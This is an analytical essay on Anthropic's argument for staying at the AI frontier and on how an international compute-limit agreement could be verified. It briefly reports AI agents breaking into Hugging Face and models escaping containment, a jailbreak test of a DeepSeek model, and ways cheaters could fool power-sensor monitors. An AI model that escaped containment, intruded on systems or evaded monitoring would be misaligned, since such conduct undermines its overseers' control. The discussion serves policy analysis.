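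## The argument that careful developers should stay at the frontier

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it believed that a careful developer who stopped would leave the frontier to less careful ones. That belief is part of a longer argument, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made in essays and interviews since 2024. It has four premises:

1. If careful developers stop, hostile or careless ones will continue.
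2. A lead held by companies in democracies deters hostile states.
3. A careful company at the frontier raises other companies' standards by more than it speeds up the race.
4. Whoever holds a lead can spend part of it on safety when it matters.

The claims about deterrence and using up a lead apply to companies in democratic countries as a group. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of every Chinese developer, and the American lead would barely change. A government could accept everything Amodei says about China and still have little reason to care whether Anthropic survives. To justify its place at the frontier, Anthropic has to make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

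### If careful developers stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. The claim is hard to dispute when applied to a single company. If Anthropic stopped, its chips would go to other customers and its engineers would soon have other jobs.

Amodei similarly claimed that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states "would simply keep going". They might, but perhaps more slowly. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) credits Chinese developers with world-class talent but argues that they have stayed close to the frontier partly by exploiting gaps in export controls and copying American models. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that distillation keeps Chinese laboratories "right on our heels". If copying matters that much, Chinese developers would slow down after catching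 up with American companies that had stopped, because they would have no newer models to copy.

Suppose China is three months behind and owes half its speed to copying. If American companies paused for a year, China would catch up after three months and then advance at half speed, ending the year four and a half months ahead rather than nine. *America First*, a speculative post on the Substack mtslive, suggests that American companies could also keep their lead while slowing the public release of new capabilities, which would slow their followers. It also proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models, which would replace the guess of one-half in this example with an estimate.

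China might also agree to slow down. Amodei wrote in January that he could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian states to stop. But before a US-China dialogue on AI in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw signs of an opening and urged both governments to discuss moderating the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei rules out most stronger measures by saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Such a forecast can help make itself true, because a Chinese official who hears that American companies cannot stop has little reason to think Chinese restraint would achieve anything.

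Amodei's position has changed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though he saw room for a slight one if chip controls held China back. In July he joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). By September he was calling for companies to slow the growth of capabilities (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

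He still rejects stopping. The remaining premise, that careful developers should not stop alone, is easier to defend than the claim that a joint slowdown is impossible. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July statement complained that the industry was asking Washington to halt work it could in theory halt itself. The critics are right that each company could halt its own work, but no company can halt its rivals' work.

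### From a lead to deterrence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how a lead in AI might deter adversaries. A coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", would scale up AI quickly and deny adversaries the chips to do the same. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to fight a stronger opponent.

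In his January essay, he argues that second place would be so dangerous because only comparably powerful AI could defend against AI-guided drones and cyberattacks, and because the leader might become impossible to catch as each generation of AI helps build the next. He also isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, described earlier, count against only this last worry.

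The US government makes a narrower version of the claim. On 20 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is deterrence by denial, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But hackers can still use existing Chinese models, so the American lead protects only people whose software has been patched.

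Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that having the best model matters most for armed forces in general. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he said that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology matters more than getting it first or even having the best version. In 1940, for example, France had at least as many tanks as Germany, some of them better armoured, but the German army concentrated its tanks and gave them radios. Scharre sees the United States and China in an "adoption competition" between military organisations, and notes that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

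Scharre also points out that rivals can count aircraft and tanks but can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so an advantage it can't see may not deter it. An American lead in software could therefore be useful in a war but fail to prevent one. Demonstrating the lead would help, but it would also show the adversary what to copy or defend against.

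In its paper, Anthropic expects that a government controlling a model with a new ability in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination would field it "in weeks, not years". It also says that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. That timetable is plausible for hacking, where Scharre also expects the fastest adoption. It is much less plausible for drones, because an army has to build the machines, train its soldiers and change how units work together. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic. It can add later models more quickly, but it will still waste most of a short lead.

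Anthropic partly concedes Scharre's point by accepting that China could make up for weaker models if it spread near-frontier AI through its economy and security services faster than the United States. On that view, the United States might gain more militarily from using its current models well than from staying a few more months ahead.

The entente also has a problem with assurance. A threat deters poorly if adversaries face it even when they show restraint, and they may fear the entente however peacefully they behave if its purpose is to make them give up competing. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and notes that the United States had just invaded another country. Amodei does rank democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of those who might use AI to seize power, and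 he wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. Those limits would protect Americans from their own government but do little to reassure Beijing.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his answer to the problem of replacement a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

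A responsible developer can also influence its competitors through regulators. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that when one company behaves much more responsibly than the rest, governments have more reason to act against the others, and that the threat alone can improve those companies' behaviour.

Part of the record supports him, since rivals soon adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. But the effect has been uneven, and xAI and DeepSeek still got an F for safety in July 2026. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The recruiting mechanism can hardly work in China, because an engineer there choosing between Alibaba and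 Moonshot probably never gets an offer from Anthropic.

When other companies adopt the leading company's methods, they also adopt any flaws in them. In his January essay, Amodei warned that AI systems across the industry share training and alignment techniques, which could all fail in the same way. Those techniques become more alike as the race to the top succeeds.

Amodei also admits there is "a real tension". A leading company can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals hurry to match its models, and imitators can train on the models' answers. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, one Chinese security analyst compared the model to a fully automatic Gatling gun and said China was still sharpening its swords. An analyst who thinks that way is likely to recommend a faster Chinese programme.

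Suppose the industry carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's example cuts that by a fifth, to 8 per cent. If its presence also leaves less time for safety research, and this raises the remaining risk by a quarter, the total returns to 10 per cent and Anthropic has not reduced the risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Both claims may be true, but the sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, and a sincere company can still add more risk by speeding up the race than it removes by improving standards.

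A careful developer could instead stay slightly behind the frontier. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from second place, only less powerfully. A company three months behind the leader could study nearly the same models and publish the same safety research, while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. But a developer that chose second place would lose customers, and eventually the money and compute for safety research on frontier models. Amodei estimated in the ChinaTalk interview that a model's strength accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of how much it matters as a competitor. This is an argument about Anthropic's revenue, and treating it as an argument about safety requires some evidence that the revenue improves safety more than the extra speed harms it.

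In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks commercial ambition has already won. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about and was not worried enough to delay going public. He also argues that Amodei's proposals for regulation all favour Anthropic, and that private monitoring fails without a government to enforce it. Amodei and Karpf are closer on enforcement than Karpf suggests, since Amodei wrote in January that legislation was the only solution to irresponsible companies. Their remaining disagreement is about how much influence the industry should have over the law.

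### How many months a lead can buy

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry about both China's unsafe AI and Chinese domination.

The measured lead is much shorter than two years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag in September at about four months on Epoch AI's capability index and 4.4 months by the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI estimated in October that the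 lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

All these figures are approximate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. American companies have much stronger ones internally, which would lengthen their lead, but Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to be withholding their best models too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more", and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

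Suppose a leader is L months ahead of a follower and both normally progress at the same pace. If the leader slows to a fraction s of that pace and the follower doesn't slow, the lead shrinks by 1 − s months each month and runs out after L/(1 − s) months. A three-month lead therefore lasts three months if the leader pauses completely (s = 0) and six months if it works at half speed. In those six months the leader does three months' worth of work, so it delays its own progress by three months, just as it would by pausing. Slowing down makes the lead last longer than pausing does, but it doesn't increase the total delay possible before the follower catches up.

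The table shows how much delay several leads allow. The last column gives the average time before the lead disappears, assuming a 10 per cent chance at the end of each month that someone steals the leading model and wipes out the rest of the lead.

| Lead | Delay from spending a quarter, as in Amodei's example | Delay from spending all of it | Average if theft is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (overall, December 2026) | About 3 weeks | 3 months | 2.7 months |
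| 6.5 months (cybersecurity, October 2026) | About 7 weeks | 6.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 24 months | 9.2 months |

The United States could still pause briefly without losing its lead. A pause as long as OpenAI's eleven days in September would use up about an eighth of a 93-day lead. But in the same month Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is four to eight times the entire lead. On current figures, the United States can't delay for as long as he wants and stay ahead, which is probably the best reason for his turn towards coordination with other companies and with China.

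The 10 per cent risk of theft is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact figure. Theft takes only about a tenth off a three-month lead but more than half off a two-year one, because a longer lead gives thieves more time. Theft also does the most damage during a pause, because a developer working at full speed can restore its lead with its next model and a paused one cannot. The thief would gain less than the table implies, since a stolen copy does not come with the chips needed to run it widely. Even so, a country that plans to use its lead to slow down has to protect its model weights much better than one that plans to keep developing at full speed.

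Amodei told ChinaTalk that there are two ways to get a longer lead, accelerating or holding the adversary back. He prefers holding the adversary back through export controls, because accelerating leaves less time for care. Anthropic's paper claims that American companies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the gaps in its controls and stopped distillation. This is the most coherent version of the argument, because it would lengthen the lead without requiring anyone to build faster. However, the estimate comes from an interested party, and the two lower rows of the table show hoped-for rather than measured results.

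Using the American lead to slow down AI development also requires a decision that no single company can make. If Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI and Google would keep the American lead and take Anthropic's customers. Amodei proposes binding all American developers with the same law. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Legislators that slow won't notice a danger, agree on a response and enforce it within three months, so they would have to pass the law beforehand and let a regulator trigger the slowdown.

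### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a response to Amodei's entente, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks the argument fails however long the lead is. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either builds AI that matches humans at all mental work. He argues that people are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it, so a lead would only determine whose AI escapes control.

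Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He says a company with a secret plan would want to share it, since it would rather lose to a rival that could control its AI than to one that could not. He wants countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Developers of anything more powerful would first have to give regulators quantitative guarantees, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects each government to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and says the United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

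This proposal needs less trust than a treaty, because a government that believed it would lose control of an AI would not want its own companies to build one. But a government that did not believe this would have little reason to give up a possible military advantage. It is also hard to define which systems count as tools when one general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs and users keep finding new ones.

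One reader who replied to Tegmark said the main disagreement is over whether loss of control is more likely and worse than lasting authoritarian rule. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 15 per cent but cuts the chance of worldwide dictatorship from 30 to 10 per cent. Racing is then the better choice for someone who considers the two equally bad, because the combined chance falls from 35 to 25 per cent, but not for someone who considers losing control more than twice as bad. Tegmark would reject the 15 per cent as far too low. Amodei might object that 5 per cent is too much risk to accept for standing still, since careless developers would impose some of that risk anyway.

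Amodei replies that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back, and he thinks the right choices can make that risk very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Events since 2024 have supported each man on some points. Researchers can now look inside models in ways that barely existed a few years ago. But OpenAI's models escaped containment twice in one summer, which makes it harder to argue that a careful developer could build something dangerous in a sealed laboratory and study it there first.

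### Resignations and the call to leave

Some of the people the race to the top is supposed to attract have turned against it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported the resignation in its newsletter, along with a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. So a researcher can take the danger about as seriously as Coxon does and still think the work is worth doing from inside the company.

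By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

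The case for leaving is that safety staff lend their skill and reputation to a race they consider dangerous, and that their presence lets a company call itself careful. An objection is that less worried people will replace them. If half the safety staff in Parmy Olson's count left, their share of the workforce would fall from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent, and the companies would probably keep developing AI.

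However, if companies change their practices when a few candidates turn them down over safety, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests, they should also notice when experienced staff resign over it. A resignation is most likely to put pressure on a company when the person is hard to replace and says publicly what would have to change. Scattered, silent departures would mostly remove the people best placed to object.

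The broadest attack was a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also criticise the company for dropping its promise to pause in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. Signatories with such different aims may agree that Anthropic contradicts itself but disagree about what it should do instead.

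The accusation about self-improving AI is hard to dismiss. Anthropic has told investors that it needs such AI, and Amodei wrote in September that work on it was starting at Anthropic and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His defence is that Anthropic wants rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. His November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and describes first voluntary steps in that direction. Anthropic can consistently ask for such limits while keeping pace with its rivals, but it is still adding to the danger. Until a law exists, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's leaders to recognise when they ought to stop, and to stop even if their competitors do not.

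## How an agreement could be checked

A promise to stop at a dangerous point is worth much more if rivals can check it. Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that a party is keeping an agreement. Verification matters most to a party that is considering holding back. If a government slows its own companies and its rival does not slow down too, it gives up its lead and gets nothing in return.

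### What each promise leaves behind

The parties could promise not to train any model with more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). A large training run uses thousands of chips and enough electricity for several thousand homes, so a party that cheated would have to hide both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Many near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly over the upper limit, so the treaty would come close to a freeze.

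A ban on all large training is easier to check than a cap on its size. Under a ban, inspectors only need to establish that chips are running approved, finished models (inference). Under a cap, they have to add up how much training each party has done. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers the cap technically harder but warns against neglecting it, because it would let some training continue.

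A limit on the pace of progress is harder to define, since a company can build a better model with better methods and no extra chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using "perplexity" to pace the industry (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. A limit based on perplexity would catch improvements from better algorithms, which a limit on operations would miss. But inspectors can only test models they know about, and later training can make a model much more useful without lowering its perplexity.

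A promise never to launch a major strike without a human decision would be hard to verify by counting equipment, because the missile and its chips are the same whether or not the promise is kept. Compliance depends on the software and on what an officer does or fails to do in the minutes before launch.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Take a limit of 10^26 operations and a secret data centre with 10,000 chips. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, so together they deliver 4 × 10^18. The forbidden run takes

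10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

More chips shorten the run proportionally if fast links connect them. Better algorithms shorten it by reducing the operations needed to reach the same capability. The table gives the time in days.

| Chips | Present methods | Methods 4 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 | 72 | 29 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 14 | 6 |
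| 100,000 | 29 | 7 | 3 |

Better algorithms could also let developers avoid the limit. With methods ten times as efficient, a developer could reach the same capability using 10^25 operations without breaking it. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller sites would start to matter. At the 10^24 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 29 days, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

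### The methods and their readiness

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. One is inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people. The researchers think that each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. The table also includes the search for chips and shows how developed each method was by late 2026.

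| Method | What it reveals besides compliance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips from factory to owner | How much compute a country has and how fast it could add more | Researchers do it from public data; a compulsory register remains a proposal |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the data centres are, which also helps an attacker | In use |
| Security features inside chips | Possibly the models and code that the chips run | Common commercially, untested against a state that wants to cheat |
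| Devices that read traffic between chips | How a developer organises its training | Proposed |
| Power sensors | When a site is busy and how often it breaks down | Tried on real hardware, simulated for whole data centres |
| Re-running declared work, and cryptographic proofs | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted site or the proof conceals them | Prototyped |
| Inspectors and embedded evaluators | Almost anything they see or hear | Evaluators work in companies by invitation; no AI treaty sends inspectors |
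| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Whatever the source happens to know | In use, but not as part of any AI treaty |

The field is young. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. They covered most of the technical methods in the table.

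### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that owners hide. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on training falls.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. This would work for Huawei's chips only if China let inspectors into its factories.

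Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A tenth of that number could complete the forbidden run in a month if they were all H100s in one place.

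Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. A timing test can check whether a chip is where it is registered. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. In optical fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000 kilometres. The test would detect a chip that had moved from Texas to Shanghai but not one that had moved across town, and an owner who managed to extract the key could have another device answer.

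Cooling equipment makes a large data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

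Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, by the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use, so inspectors could look into each one. But a site with 100 H100s draws about as much as a medium-sized shop or office, and there are millions of those. Intelligence agencies can probably see more than public researchers can, but owners can also hide large sites, for example inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

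An agreement might exempt small sites because none could carry out a large training run by itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could make this exemption unsafe, because a developer could combine many small sites into one project. Slow links between the sites still slow training, but a developer violating the agreement might accept that for a much lower chance of detection.

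### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. A chip could also keep a signed log of its work for inspectors to analyse. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip, and governments might need to replace older, insecure chips.

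Devices outside the chip partly avoid that problem, because both sides can examine them and attach them to existing hardware. A network tap copies data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Researchers still have to show that they can recognise a forbidden workload from this traffic, and the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chip.

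Power sensors have the best experimental support. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. They generated artificial power records and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. In five-minute samples, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of samples without training. A day has 288 such samples, so a site that did no training would trigger about three false alarms a day. Judging a whole day at once lowers the false-alarm rate to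 0.1 per cent.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one defeated the program, and it required extreme variation in the amount of work done in each cycle. This hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs over a day. In small experiments, training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same were true at full scale, the 290-day run would take between 560 and 1,060 days, so the sensor would slow a cheat down even if it didn't catch one.

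The evidence so far comes from a model of a data centre, and other jobs with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real measurements on a smaller scale, recording the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours. He taught a program to recognise permitted work without showing it any forbidden work. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, it caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

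The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would raise more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program can treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording the program learns from.

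### Repeating and proving declared work

Developers save snapshots of a large model during training. Inspectors can pick stretches of the training run at random, repeat the computation from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. If a developer fakes 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches, inspectors who repeat 60 have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one fake.

Repeating 6 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations would still take a cluster of 1,000 chips almost six months. Both sides would have to trust that cluster, since it would hold the developer's code, data and model weights. Results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers in different ways. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool the check as an unsolved problem.

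To find undeclared work, inspectors have to estimate how much computing a site did in total, for instance from its power use, and compare that estimate with the declarations, because repeating declared work only checks what was declared. If the chips did 100 units of work and the declared jobs account for 70, the owner has to explain the other 30.

Cryptographic proofs might reveal less than repeating the calculations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each answer. It relies on a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a calculation correctly, which can keep parts of the calculation secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. A site could use them to show that it was serving an approved model,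 but a proof covers only the calculations an operator chooses to prove, so inspectors would still need a meter at the site to look for others.

### Inspectors, evaluators and informants

Human inspectors can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a locked room or a research team that has stopped publishing, but their usefulness depends on how much the host lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a task close to what a pacing agreement would require. Its best estimate was that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research by October 2026, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement had capped the speed-up at 1.5 times, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was complying.

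Anthropic also set limits on the review. Kahn reports that METR could not examine how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish Anthropic's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep both secret, but they are among the first things a rival would ask about. Invited evaluators can't insist on access, but a treaty could give inspectors the right to see certain things and to report a refusal.

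Whistle-blower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people in a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that someone does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. This is a reason to worry about automating AI research, since a project staffed mostly by AI agents would have very few people who could report it.

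### Whether detection comes in time

Finding a forbidden model after its owner has finished it may be too late. Breakout time is the time a party needs to gain a decisive advantage once it starts to cheat. If the chance of detecting the cheating is 10 per cent each month, the chance that it stays hidden for n months is 0.9^n, so the chance of detection is 47 per cent within six months and 72 per cent within twelve.

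Other governments also need time to confirm the evidence and act on it. The table allows two months for this and compares monthly detection chances of 10 and 30 per cent.

| Breakout time | Detected before the end, at 10% a month | Detected with two months to spare, at 10% | Detected with two months to spare, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| 6 months | 47% | 34% | 76% |
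| 12 months | 72% | 65% | 97% |

Breakout takes more than a training run, because the new model has to be good enough to matter and its owner still has to turn it into weapons, better chips or more research. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a secret project assumes that inspectors have found nearly all existing chips. If AI could automate its own improvement in days or weeks, as David Abecassis argues, the monthly odds of detection are almost irrelevant once that process begins, so inspectors would have to catch the preparations.

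In the earlier sabotage example, deterring a bid for dominance required a 91 per cent chance of detecting and stopping it, or 55 per cent if the government could keep a valuable AI programme by complying. With a 10 per cent monthly chance of detection and a breakout time of a year, the chance of detecting the bid with two months to spare is 65 per cent. That is too low for the 91 per cent threshold, but enough for the 55 per cent threshold if the response is reliable. With a breakout time of six months, the same monthly chance of detection is too low for either threshold.

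Using several methods together makes detecting a cheat considerably more likely. If three independent methods each have a 10 per cent chance of detecting one in a month, together they have a 27 per cent chance in a month and about an 85 per cent chance over six months. The gain is smaller if one trick defeats them all. For example, a cheat who moves chips to an unknown building avoids the power sensors, network taps and inspectors at once.

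### What checking gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. A government must see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying, but whatever it sees may also help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if the inspected country can safely give enough access to expose cheating.

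The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 met that condition. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were large and had no civilian use, and inspectors could watch crews destroy them. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warhead configurations. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without having to take a warhead apart.

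Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on intelligence when it later accused Russia of building a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty's success with inspectors is therefore weak evidence of how well it could work without them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the opposite case. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built an enormous programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected weapons work, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

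If each month had brought a 10 per cent chance of proof, someone would almost certainly have exposed the programme within four years. It lasted well over a decade, so 10 per cent may be optimistic for a determined state. Inspections would also have been harder than under the INF Treaty, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. Inspectors would have needed to look closely at ordinary companies, which had commercial secrets to protect.

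Large AI data centres are harder to check than missiles but easier than biological weapons. They are easy to see and depend on a few suppliers, but the same chips may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Daley points out that records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and how a company organises its most valuable work. An adversary could also store the records and learn more from them later with better AI.

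He fears these problems make each other worse. A government that worries about spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side is then less sure that nobody is cheating, and opponents of the agreement at home demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases worries about spying. Better analysis by AI helps inspectors and spies equally, so it does not necessarily make a deal easier.

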